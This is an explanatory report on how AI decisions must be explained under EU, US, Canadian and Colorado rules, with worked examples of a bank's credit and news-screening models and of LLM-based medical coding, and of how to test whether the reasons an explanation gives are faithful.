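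*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) lists banks' duties to disclose the use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan or new account, and let them correct mistakes. Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted rules to implement the act. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules extend the definition of financial services to managing existing loans and collecting debts. The rules also specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

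| Rule | Who owes the duty, and to whom | What they owe | Reasons for the individual decision? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | A system and instructions that let the deployer interpret outputs | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, for the benefit of the people overseeing the system | A design that lets them understand, question and override outputs | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
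| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, unless other EU law already gives the right | August 2026 on its wording; uncertain in practice until December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller to the person whose data it uses | Meaningful information about the logic actually applied | Yes, for solely automated decisions | In force |
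| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller to the same person | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Not in the article itself | In force |
| Colorado's AI law | Company using the system to consumer | Notice, explanation, correction of data and, with exceptions, human review | Yes, for consequential decisions | January 2027 |

### Reasons that help a person object

The Court of Justice wanted explanations to help people challenge decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the most popular explanation methods are poorly suited to this. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, where a person accepts a loan refusal as correct and wants to know what to do differently, such as paying off another loan. Someone who contests the refusal thinks the bank has made a mistake and needs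 evidence of it.

Three versions of the bank's decision show what could count as a mistake. Ideally, the bank would refuse exactly those applicants who would default, but it cannot know in advance who they are. It therefore settles for a rule:

refuse if p(x) > τ

Here x is the true information about the applicant, p(x) is the true probability of default given that information, and τ is the risk the bank accepts, in this case 50 per cent. The bank does not know p(x), so it compares τ with the model's estimate from the data on file, which may contain errors. The applicant has grounds to object if the estimate is above 50 per cent but the true probability is below it. The applicant would have a still stronger case with proof that they would have repaid.

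A counterfactual cannot show that the bank misjudged the applicant's own letter. The bank's old classifier scored the letter at 77 per cent, or 43 per cent with one fewer "overdue". The applicant could protest that two nearly identical letters cannot deserve opposite decisions. If so, the bank has misjudged one of them, but the error may be in accepting the altered letter rather than refusing the real one. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about LIME and about Anchors, a method that looks for features sufficient to produce the output. Together with common sense, these methods can expose an error near the applicant's case, but cannot show that the decision in that case was wrong.

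Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of better evidence. The applicant might show that the bank's data are wrong, for example because a scanner read one page twice and counted an extra "overdue". With the correct count, the score is 43 per cent, and the bank's own rule no longer supports the refusal. New facts might also outweigh the score, such as proof that the overdue invoices were for money customers owed the applicant. Or equally well-supported models might disagree about the applicant, which would make the refusal look arbitrary. Probably only the bank could supply this last kind. The researchers argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence.

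This makes Colorado's requirement to show customers their data more useful than it may seem. A list of data explains a neural network poorly, but it can reveal the page that was scanned twice, which a faithful ranking of influential words might miss.

Other writers doubt that technical explanations can satisfy these laws at all. Górski calls them a "regulatory fiction". *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal explanations presuppose causes and justifications that most modern models cannot provide, so the new rights give people false reassurance. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) is less sweeping. It compares several fields of European and German law and finds that each needs explanations with different properties. It also finds that current methods do not fully meet those needs, especially for correctness and for estimates of their own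 certainty. The scanner example suggests that the sweeping criticism goes too far, since a person can sometimes overturn a decision without understanding the model.

### What eight experts expect of the AI Act

Some specialists worry that companies will comply with the AI Act without helping anyone. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) approached 50 people and interviewed eight between December 2024 and March 2025. All eight were based in Europe and had at least five years' experience in law, policy or AI. They included consultants, a data engineer, two researchers on explainable NLP and the head of a small AI training company. Only one was described as a legal expert.

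The interviewees were most concerned that the Act gives too little specific guidance. An account executive at a software company said that it "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Two interviewees said that making a model more interpretable reduces its accuracy, and three said that companies lack people with the skills to use explanation tools. The 2026 amendment is unlikely to help with skills, because it replaced a duty to ensure that staff had enough knowledge of AI with a duty to take measures that support such knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level.

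Three of the eight interviewees feared box-ticking. The legal expert expected "superficial explanations just to meet regulations", the head of the training company expected "easy but ineffective solutions", and an AI governance consultant gave a similar warning. These were predictions, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. Some interviewees also work for firms that sell advice or training, which would be in more demand if compliance were difficult. Still, the fear is plausible, because in the exercise at Daimler Truck described earlier, participants who tried in good faith to write an explainability requirement ended up discussing its wording more than its use.

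The experts wanted clearer standards, rules for each sector and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out ways of complying under supervision. Clearer standards alone would not prevent box-ticking, because a company that only has to show that an explanation exists can meet even a precise standard with a useless one. A better standard would test whether readers can use the explanation.

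### Acceptance criteria for the bank's network

To make "must be explainable" testable, the bank needs acceptance criteria, which are conditions the team can check before release. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is one starting point. It translates the Act's duties into three properties of an explanation: faithfulness, robustness (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and complexity. It marks each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified.

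The criteria below add tests with people. The numbers are illustrative, and a real bank would have to defend its own.

| Reader | What must be true | How the team checks it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | The stated reasons really drive the score | In 500 refused letters, deleting the three phrases given as reasons lowers the score more than deleting three random phrases of similar length, at least 95 per cent of the time | No release |
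| Validator | Trivial changes do not alter the reasons | After a change of date format, the main reason stays the same in at least 95 per cent of 500 letters | No release |
| Loan officer | Explanations help officers catch mistakes | Forty officers judge letters with planted faults, such as a page scanned twice; the half with explanations must catch clearly more faults | No release |
| Loan officer | The explanation is short and quick | No more than five reasons, within three seconds | Release with a deadline for repair |
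| Sole trader | The applicant knows what data the bank used and how | Thirty sole traders read a sample refusal; at least 24 describe this correctly and know how to object | No release |
| Sole trader | Correcting the data has an effect | Staff submit 20 corrections; each gets a new score and a human decision within five working days | No release |

The word-counting classifier illustrates the first check. Deleting both uses of "overdue" lowers the score of its sample letter from 77 to 14 per cent, so an explanation that gives this word as the reason for the refusal passes. Deleting "renewed" raises the score to 88 per cent, so an explanation based on that word fails, even if it sounds sensible.

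The tests with people guard better against box-ticking, but they are less precise. If 24 of 30 sole traders understand the refusal, the true share among all such applicants could be from about 63 to 90 per cent. The bank could test more people or accept the uncertainty, but it should decide before it sees the result. It should also recruit sole traders who do not work with the bank's staff, since those who do may already know what the letter is supposed to mean.

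Under these criteria, an explanation's speed is a feature and its faithfulness is a requirement, as long as somebody enforces the last column. The specification should therefore name the person who can refuse the release and record any exception that person grants. It should also require the team to repeat the checks whenever the supplier updates the network, because an explanation method that was faithful to the old version may not be faithful to the new one.

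## Finance: reasons for validators, supervisors and customers

Banks and insurers use language systems to screen the news for trouble with their clients, sort complaints, assess insurance claims and draft memos for the committees that approve loans. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial firms still use AI mostly to improve internal productivity and are cautious about critical uses, especially those involving customers.

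People need different kinds of explanation in different cases. A credit officer who doubts a revenue figure in a memo wants to see the page of the accounts it came from, and gains little from learning why the LLM chose its words. A complaints clerk can read a wrongly sorted complaint and send it to the right team, but a customer whose insurer rejects a claim has nothing comparable to check. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors considers explanations of claims decisions especially important.

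### One client, from article to file

The hypothetical bank has a client called Marlow Timber. Every day a classifier reads 10,000 news articles and estimates the probability that each one reports wrongdoing by a client. One morning it gives a probability of 91 per cent to a regional newspaper story reporting that prosecutors have charged a director of Marlow Timber with evading customs duty. An analyst receives an alert with the story's key sentences highlighted and a short summary written by an LLM.

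The analyst has to check that this is the right Marlow Timber, that the article reports a charge and not a rumour, and that the director still works there. The highlights show her the passage so she can judge it herself. If she reads the whole article, a badly chosen highlight does little harm. The summary is riskier, because an LLM can turn "charged" into "convicted" and a busy analyst may copy the summary's wording into the file.

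She raises the client's risk rating and asks for its customs records. A year later, an auditor or supervisor should be able to see why she did so without asking her. The file therefore needs the article as it stood that day, the score, the version of the model, the highlighted passage and her own reasons. It also needs the LLM's summary because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, an LLM picks each word partly at random, so the same article may produce a different summary next time.

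Articles that the classifier does not flag create no alert or file. Only a validator is likely to notice if the classifier misses stories that mention the charge in the last paragraph, or if it raises the score of any article naming a particular country.

If the bank closes Marlow Timber's account, the company will want to know why. It may never find out, because many countries forbid a bank to tell a client that it has reported a suspicion of money laundering. Validators and supervisors are then the only people who can check the system on the client's behalf.

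### What underwriters and claim handlers ask for

Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, in *Identifying XAI User Needs* (2024), studied two systems that financial companies in a Dutch research project were already using. One company lends to businesses. Its system estimates the chance that a credit request will be approved and shows the three factors that contributed most. The other supplies insurers with a system that scores claims for fraud risk and shows the top five factors. In both cases, an employee without technical training makes the final decision.

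The researchers interviewed five people at each company to find needs that academic work had neglected. For comparison, they reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations on users and listed 30 properties measured in them, such as whether an explanation was satisfying, compact or easy to understand. They did not show the list to the interviewees.

People at both companies wanted explanations they could act on. An engineer at the fraud company said investigators understood why the model had flagged a claim but asked, "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?" Only one of the 73 papers had measured whether people could act on the explanations. Marlow Timber's analyst would have the same problem with a list of influential words. An alert that also told her to compare the director's name with the company register would save her some work.

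Interviewees at the fraud company also felt that the explanations lacked a coherent narrative. A claim handler thinks in scenarios, such as a customer who insures a car, reports it stolen a week later and turns out to know the only witness. A list of five factors splits such a scenario into separate items. Nobody at the lender raised this problem, and the researchers suggest that approving credit is more like checking factors one by one.

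People at both companies treated the output as a starting point and added knowledge from outside the system. A former underwriter called the bank data "a very good starting point" that needed qualitative information alongside it.

The evidence is thin, particularly on narratives. The people interviewed at the fraud company were developers and consultants who spoke for claim handlers. Kim and colleagues chose the three themes by judgement and do not describe either product as a language system. The request for a narrative also deserves some caution, because an LLM could easily connect five unrelated factors in a convincing fraud story, and the handler might then accuse an honest customer. A safer narrative would link each step to a document and mark any connection the system had only inferred.

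### Why validators need to see inside

Inside a bank, the need for explanations comes mainly from model validation, because independent reviewers must assess a model that other people built.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, issued SR 11-7, supervisory guidance that remained the main American text on model risk management for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

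SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and early tests. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring shows whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change.

Interpretability is part of assessing a model's conceptual soundness. A traditional credit model is usually based on a theory, such as that people with more debt relative to their income default more often, and a validator can ask whether the theory makes sense. A neural network that processes news has no such theory. The agencies write that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory.

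The bank's validator could collect the words that most often raise the news classifier's score across a thousand alerts and look for any that have nothing to do with wrongdoing. She could also run a simple word-counting classifier on the same articles and read the ones where the two models disagree.

Outcomes analysis alone could leave a validator unaware of many missed cases. Suppose the classifier raises 50 alerts a day, leaving 9,950 articles that nobody reads. If she checks 300 of these at random and finds no real case, up to about 1 per cent could still be missed cases, or about 100 articles a day. To lower that limit to ten a day, she would have to read about 3,000 articles. With an explanation that shows what the model ignores, she can decide where to look first.

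The agencies also say that "effective challenge" needs people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Only standing gives a validator the power to require explanations before a model is released. That power is limited, because under SR 26-2 a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds controls, such as restricting the model's use.

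Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate. The agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or method, but still call it sound practice to understand the product's design and conceptual soundness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Japan's supervisors accept that validation may have to rely on the best information available, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a supplier's model that the firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

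### A weaker text than the one before

An American bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring SR 26-2, because the agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The change in April also removed a more direct provision on explainability. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, rescinds an August 2021 booklet that covered AI and was part of the Comptroller's Handbook, the manual for the agency's examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, when a model's soundness was difficult to evaluate, the booklet called for a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. It also called for examiners to check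 whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. In SR 26-2, interpretability measures are one option among several.

A bank's validators may keep asking for explanations because they still have to defend their opinion of the model to internal audit. But a developer who wants to release an unexplained model can now point out that no American guidance on model risk specifically calls for an explanation.

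### The systems that SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, which produces new text or images, or to agentic AI, which acts with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software not based on statistical theory.

The guidance therefore covers only part of Marlow Timber's alert. It covers the news classifier, because that is a statistical model that generates nothing. It does not cover a rule that flags every article containing "fraud", or the LLM that writes the summary, although that LLM is the part most likely to put a false sentence in the file. An LLM that returns only a score is a less clear case, because it does a classifier's job but is still a generative model. A bank could reasonably argue that the guidance does not cover it.

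Under SR 26-2, a bank should still govern tools that the guidance excludes, using its own risk management to decide how. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agentic AI, by themselves. In April the agencies also said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. By May the OCC was signalling that it would issue guidance on governing AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

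The OCC issued that guidance on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence*. The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what earlier law called artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary products as well as very advanced ones. The document is a framework for bank examiners, and the OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems. Its sixteen components include permitted use, human oversight, compliance, testing and documentation.

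Examiners may judge a system's risk by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight more than by its sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The principle is sensible, but it could lead examiners to underrate the risk of LLM-drafted loan memos. An LLM that drafts a memo cannot lend money, but if it leaves out a lawsuit against the borrower, the credit committee may approve a loan it would otherwise have refused.

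According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider explainability when it classifies a use of AI, along with factors such as whether an action is reversible and how it affects customers. Under the framework, a bank's legal duties stay the same even when a system's opacity makes an outcome harder to explain. The framework sets no standard for an adequate explanation and creates no new expectations for banks. But banks typically comply closely with such documents even when they are not binding, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

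Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. The group argued that the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It also said the OCC had left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and had been inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

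The complaint about inconsistency has some basis. The OCC tells banks they need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, while Morrison Foerster says a board may set one. The two statements are compatible, but they give banks little direction. The complaint about rejected applicants is only partly right, because a different law already requires American lenders to give those applicants reasons. But the framework does not give examiners a way to test whether the reasons are true.

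Canada's Guideline E-23 is broader. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. A Canadian bank would therefore probably validate Marlow Timber's news classifier and the LLM that writes the summary under the same guideline. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the 2023 draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, validators were expected to make sure that the people concerned could understand the model.

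| Document | Status | Generative AI | Treatment of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | Replaced in April 2026 | Predates it | Implied: business staff should be able to question a model whose outputs make no sense |
| OCC handbook booklet (US, 2021) | Rescinded in April 2026 | Covered AI in general | Is the model explainable enough for its use? |
| SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | Guidance without enforceable standards | Excluded | Interpretability measures are one way to assess soundness |
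| OCC framework (US, November 2026) | Aid for examiners | Its main subject | Explainability is one possible factor in rating risk |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Applies from May 2027 | Definition of a model includes AI | In the 2023 draft, validators ensure that the people concerned can understand the model |

### What a refused borrower must receive

The strongest American duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law that is not specific to AI. It forbids discrimination in lending and entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision.

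The rule covers businesses as well as consumers, but a company with revenue above $1 million has to ask for the reasons. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) says that this act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act also require lenders to explain higher rates accurately. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If the bank had bought its text score from such a company, the applicant would know where to dispute the data.

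Regulation B requires much less than a full explanation of the model. Its official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. But the reasons must be the real ones, even if their connection with creditworthiness would surprise the applicant.

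The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. According to Law360's *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services*, the bureau warned in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must still send a compliant notice. The second circular dealt with lenders that pick the nearest reason from a sample form when the actual reason for the decision is not on it. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

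The duty remains because it comes from the act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted. Lenders have lost an official account of how the bureau would apply the rule to a neural network, which was also convenient for applicants to quote. A lender might now feel safer ticking a vague box on the sample form, but it would still have to show that the box matched the principal reason for its decision.

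The bureau had also begun to examine lenders' methods. A law firm's post on LexBlog describes a special edition of the bureau's Supervisory Highlights as its clearest direction yet on how lenders derive reasons for refusal from machine learning models. The bureau was sceptical of data not directly connected to an applicant's financial behaviour, since such data can stand in for a legally protected characteristic. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve gave a similar warning about rent and employment records in November 2026. The same objection applies to loan letters, because a model may infer something about an applicant's race or religion from a neighbourhood or church mentioned in passing.

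### Turning a text score into a reason

Suppose the bank's new neural network is one part of a larger credit model that also uses account data. An American café owner applies for a loan. The bank starts from the score of a typical approved applicant, −1.2, and adds the contribution of each factor in her application. Her letter adds 1.4, recent overdrafts add 0.6 and her short time in business adds 0.3, while steady card sales subtract 0.5. The total is 0.6. The formula from the bank's old classifier converts this into a 65 per cent probability of default, and the bank refuses any application above 50 per cent.

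The letter contributed most, but "your letter scored badly" would be no better than telling her she had missed a qualifying score. The bank has to find out which parts of the letter raised the score. Suppose an attribution method assigns 1.0 to the phrase "we lost our largest customer" and 0.4 to "overdue", which she used to describe invoices her catering clients had not paid.

| Factor | Contribution | Possible wording in the notice | What the bank must check |
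|---|---|---|---|
| "we lost our largest customer" | +1.0 | Loss of a major customer | The network reacts to the loss and not to any mention of a large customer |
| Overdrawn on nine days in three months | +0.6 | Recent overdrafts | The account data are right |
| "overdue" | +0.4 | Late payment by your customers | The network can tell money owed to her from money she owes |
| Fourteen months in business | +0.3 | Time in business | The start date is right |

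For the first check, the bank deletes the phrase. The total falls to −0.4 and the probability to 40 per cent, so the phrase did affect the decision. This doesn't show that the network used the phrase's meaning. To test that, the bank can change "lost" to "won" and run the letter again. If the phrase still adds about 1.0, the network is reacting to "largest customer", and "loss of a major customer" would be a false reason even though it sounds sensible.

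The true reason would then be that her letter mentioned a large customer. The bank would be unlikely to want to put that in the notice, and rewording the notice would not help, because the fault is in the network. The duty to give accurate reasons can therefore expose an error that validators missed, if someone tests the reasons before the bank sends them.

The word "overdue" shows how a sample form can mislead. A clerk who sees it at the top of a list might tick a box about late payments on the applicant's own debts, even though the café owner has always paid on time. The owner would receive a specific, plausible but wrong reason, and might spend weeks disputing a credit record that contains no mistake.

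All of this assumes that the attributions are right. FinRegLab advises lenders to check that an explanation technique is reliable in the context where they use it. A method that works on a table of twenty financial variables may do badly on a four-hundred-word letter, where the meaning of each word depends on the words around it.

The bank could reduce the problem by using a language system to extract a few facts from the letter, such as whether the business has lost a major customer, instead of scoring the letter. The system could quote the sentence that supports each fact. An interpretable model would then use the facts, and a loan officer or the applicant could correct them. The bank would lose whatever predictive value the rest of the letter had, but it could give reasons in a notice without guessing which parts of the letter had influenced the network's score.

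### The case for accepting less explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes let a financial firm use a model the firm cannot fully explain. The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, published their paper in September 2025.

One argument is that deep neural networks will fail current explainability requirements if supervisors read them strictly, because no one can conclusively attribute the networks' outputs to particular inputs. Explanation techniques help only partly, since they can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. But banning the networks would also have a drawback, because a better model may help a bank manage its risks and serve its clients.

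The paper therefore proposes that a supervisor could first require developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one in a variety of scenarios. The supervisor could then grant a waiver to a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The firm would need safeguards, such as frequent tests of stability, monitoring of outputs, stronger human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions.

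The argument works well for screening the news. Suppose 100 articles a month report real trouble with the bank's clients. A simple classifier finds 80 of them and a neural network finds 90, and each raises 1,000 alerts. If the network highlights no text, analysts may need two more minutes per alert, or about 33 hours a month. Most banks would accept the extra time to find ten more real cases. The analysts lose little by not knowing how the network works, because they can read the evidence in the article.

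A lender has no such evidence when it decides on a loan, since nobody can look up whether an applicant will default. It is also hard to show that a credit model is unambiguously better, because the bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid but never learns whether those it refused would have. A network that wrongly turns away sound businesses could therefore look excellent in the bank's records. Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which the paper cites for an opposing view, also doubt that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones.

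Most of the proposed safeguards are better at catching erratic behaviour than a consistent mistake. The network that refused faxed letters would pass any test of stability, because it would refuse them every time. Monitoring would show no change in its outputs, and nothing extreme would trigger a circuit breaker. A loan officer might notice, but only after seeing enough refused faxes to suspect a pattern. Good data governance is more likely to catch the mistake, if someone asks why the training data contain so many faxes from businesses that failed.

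The condition that the shortfall be limited is also hard to apply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a supervisor would have no reliable way to judge how far a model falls below a standard. In the United States, SR 26-2 sets no explainability standard from which a bank would need a waiver. But a refused borrower's right to specific reasons has no exception for accurate models, so a supervisor of model risk could not waive it.

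The paper's most convincing safeguard is a minimum for regulatory capital, the money that a bank must hold against losses. A supervisor could let a bank use an opaque model to calculate the amount, but require it to hold at least the minimum. This would limit the damage even if nobody understands the model.

A bank could protect borrowers in a similar way by letting the neural network approve applicants whom an interpretable model would refuse, but never refuse anyone whom the interpretable model would accept. The bank would bear the cost of any bad loans that the network could have prevented. Every refused applicant would have failed the interpretable model, so the bank could truthfully give that model's reasons, though it still could not explain why the network had not approved the applicant.

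## Medicine: evidence a clinician can check

Lenders could use a language system that extracts facts from a text and quotes the sentence supporting each one. Medical researchers have been building such systems since at least 2018. Most of this work concerns medical coding, in which hospital staff translate notes into standard codes for billing and statistics. Hospitals can also use language systems to flag patients at risk, summarise long records and answer clinical questions.

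The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose American version has about 70,000 diagnosis codes. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) explains that a patient's codes largely determine what the hospital is paid. It adds that opaque coding models are less acceptable to coding staff and harder to get past outside authorities. A hospital that bills for a disease the patient never had may have to return the money, so it wants to be able to show an auditor where each code came from.

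### One discharge note, two readers

Suppose a hospital discharges Mrs Hale, 71, after a week of treatment. A coding model proposes five codes based on her discharge note, which is about 2,000 words long.

| Sentence in the note | Proposed code | Words highlighted | What the coder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Treated for pneumonia with intravenous antibiotics." | Pneumonia | "pneumonia" | Accepts it |
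| "HTN, continue lisinopril." | High blood pressure | "HTN" | Accepts it |
| "Quit cigarettes twenty years ago." | Past nicotine dependence | "Quit cigarettes" | Accepts it |
| "No sign of heart failure on echocardiogram." | Heart failure | "heart failure" | Rejects it |
| "Creatinine 1.9 on admission, 1.1 at discharge." | Acute kidney injury | "Creatinine 1.9" | Asks the doctor |

The coder could read the whole note, but that would save her no time. If she sees the full sentence, she can reject heart failure in a few seconds. The two highlighted words alone would not be enough, because they look like good evidence without the "No sign of" that precedes them.

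The kidney code, by contrast, is wrong because no doctor wrote "kidney injury" in the note. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding standardises what doctors have already documented and does not draw new diagnostic conclusions. The model may well be right about Mrs Hale's kidneys, since creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and a temporary rise may mean that something injured them. But the coder can only ask whether a doctor should have documented an injury.

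The doctor has little use for most of the list, since she treated the pneumonia herself. She is interested in the creatinine values, but quoting them, though enough for a coder, does not tell her whether the kidneys were injured. To judge that, she would want to see Mrs Hale's results from before the illness and any new drugs that could have raised her creatinine.

Suppose another system reads the same note, estimates a 30 per cent risk that Mrs Hale will be back in hospital within a month, and suggests a blood test next week. Nobody can look up whether the estimate is right. The doctor can check the facts behind it, but she also needs to know how far to trust the number.

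One test is whether the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 patients who get a score of 30 per cent will return. Suppose the supplier tested the system on 40 patients of Mrs Hale's age with similar kidney results, and 12 returned. That is 30 per cent, but with so few patients the true rate could be from about 18 to 45 per cent. A doctor who knows this might order the blood test, which is cheap and harmless, but would hesitate to use the score as a reason to keep Mrs Hale in hospital.

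### How coding models came to show their evidence

An early approach, which Zhang and colleagues trace to work by Mullenbach and others in 2018, is label attention. The model turns each word of the note into a row of numbers, h, and learns another row, u, for each code. To decide on a code, it compares u with every word and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

weight of word i = e^(u·hᵢ) / (e^(u·h₁) + e^(u·h₂) + …)

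Here u·h is a single number that is high when the word matters for the code. If a note had only three words, and they scored 3, 1 and 0 for high blood pressure, their weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model combines the words in these proportions and predicts whether the code applies. Because each code has its own weights, the software can highlight different words for each code without extra computation.

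These weights were an obvious choice of explanation, but the doubts about attention described earlier apply to them too. Even with a good highlight, an expert still had to do much of the work. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, found that people needed a professional coder's skills to use the best system of the time, although its predictions were more accurate than those of human coders. The comparison with humans was rough. In *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022), which describes a similar contest, the human coders worked in a "primitive web interface".

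Researchers could not measure the quality of the highlights properly until someone recorded which words human coders relied on. Cheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with the MDACE dataset, which Beckh and colleagues later examined in detail. MDACE covers 302 hospital admissions and contains 9,499 pieces of evidence, averaging about two words each. One team of professional coders marked only as much evidence as they needed to justify each code. Another team marked all the evidence they could find in a subset of the records, which came to almost three times as much per document.

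In 2024 Edin and colleagues used the dataset to test whether a model must be trained on such markings to give good evidence. Markings are expensive because an expert has to read every note. They trained some models on the coders' evidence and others only on notes and codes, with techniques meant to reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant words. They extracted the evidence by multiplying each word's attention weight by a measure of how strongly that word affected the output. This combination beat the other methods they tried on both faithfulness and plausibility. In the paper's title, they describe the result for models trained without markings as "supervised-level explainability".

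Beckh and colleagues then tested how useful the evidence from these models would be to a coder, using 61 discharge summaries with 586 pieces of evidence marked by humans. For roughly 80 per cent of these pieces, the best model highlighted at least one of the right words. Exact matches were much rarer, but the researchers argue that directing the coder to the right part of the note is often enough. They also read the cases with no overlap and judged that in about half of them the model had found words with the same meaning elsewhere. That judgement is tentative, since the two people who made it had only basic medical knowledge and ignored the context.

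Part of the mismatch comes from the coders. Both teams had assigned the same code to the same note 331 times. One would expect the brief evidence to be part of the complete evidence, but by the researchers' strict count it was in only 55 cases. The teams' different coding rules explain some of the gap. Even so, a model that disagrees with one team's evidence may still have found a passage that the other would accept. Some of the human evidence is also poor. For a patient who had smoked years earlier, a coder marked only "in the distant past", which would not justify the code on its own.

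The study also found that the models missed more codes when they extracted only a few words of evidence, whereas the length of the human evidence made little difference. Coding software could therefore send codes with very little extracted evidence to a more experienced coder.

### A real quotation can be the wrong one

An LLM can write out the evidence as text, but it may invent a quotation. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small LLM, with eight billion parameters, to go through a note and write down each piece of evidence followed by its code. They first trained it on about 200,000 short passages, each paired with a code. Many were synthetic because real notes contain too few examples of rare diseases. They then trained it on only 248 complete documents with marked evidence. The table compares its evidence on MDACE with that of a version trained without the short passages.

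| Evidence the LLM wrote | Complete documents only | Documents and short passages |
|---|---|---|
| Appears word for word in the note | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Overlaps the coders' evidence | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Overlaps it by more than half | 47.0% | 54.2% |

Invented quotations were therefore rare, and most were small changes such as a corrected spelling. But about a quarter of the evidence did not overlap with anything the coders had marked for the code. A program that only checks whether a quotation appears in the note would pass nearly all of it, including "heart failure" in Mrs Hale's note.

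The strictest measure divides the number of words the two passages share by the number of words that appear in either. If the coder marks "Quit cigarettes" and the LLM quotes "Quit cigarettes twenty years ago", they share two words out of five. The overlap is 40 per cent, so the quotation fails, although most coders would probably prefer it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had another LLM match the passages by meaning. By that measure, the system found 73.9 per cent of the coders' evidence, so differences in wording explain only part of the disagreement.

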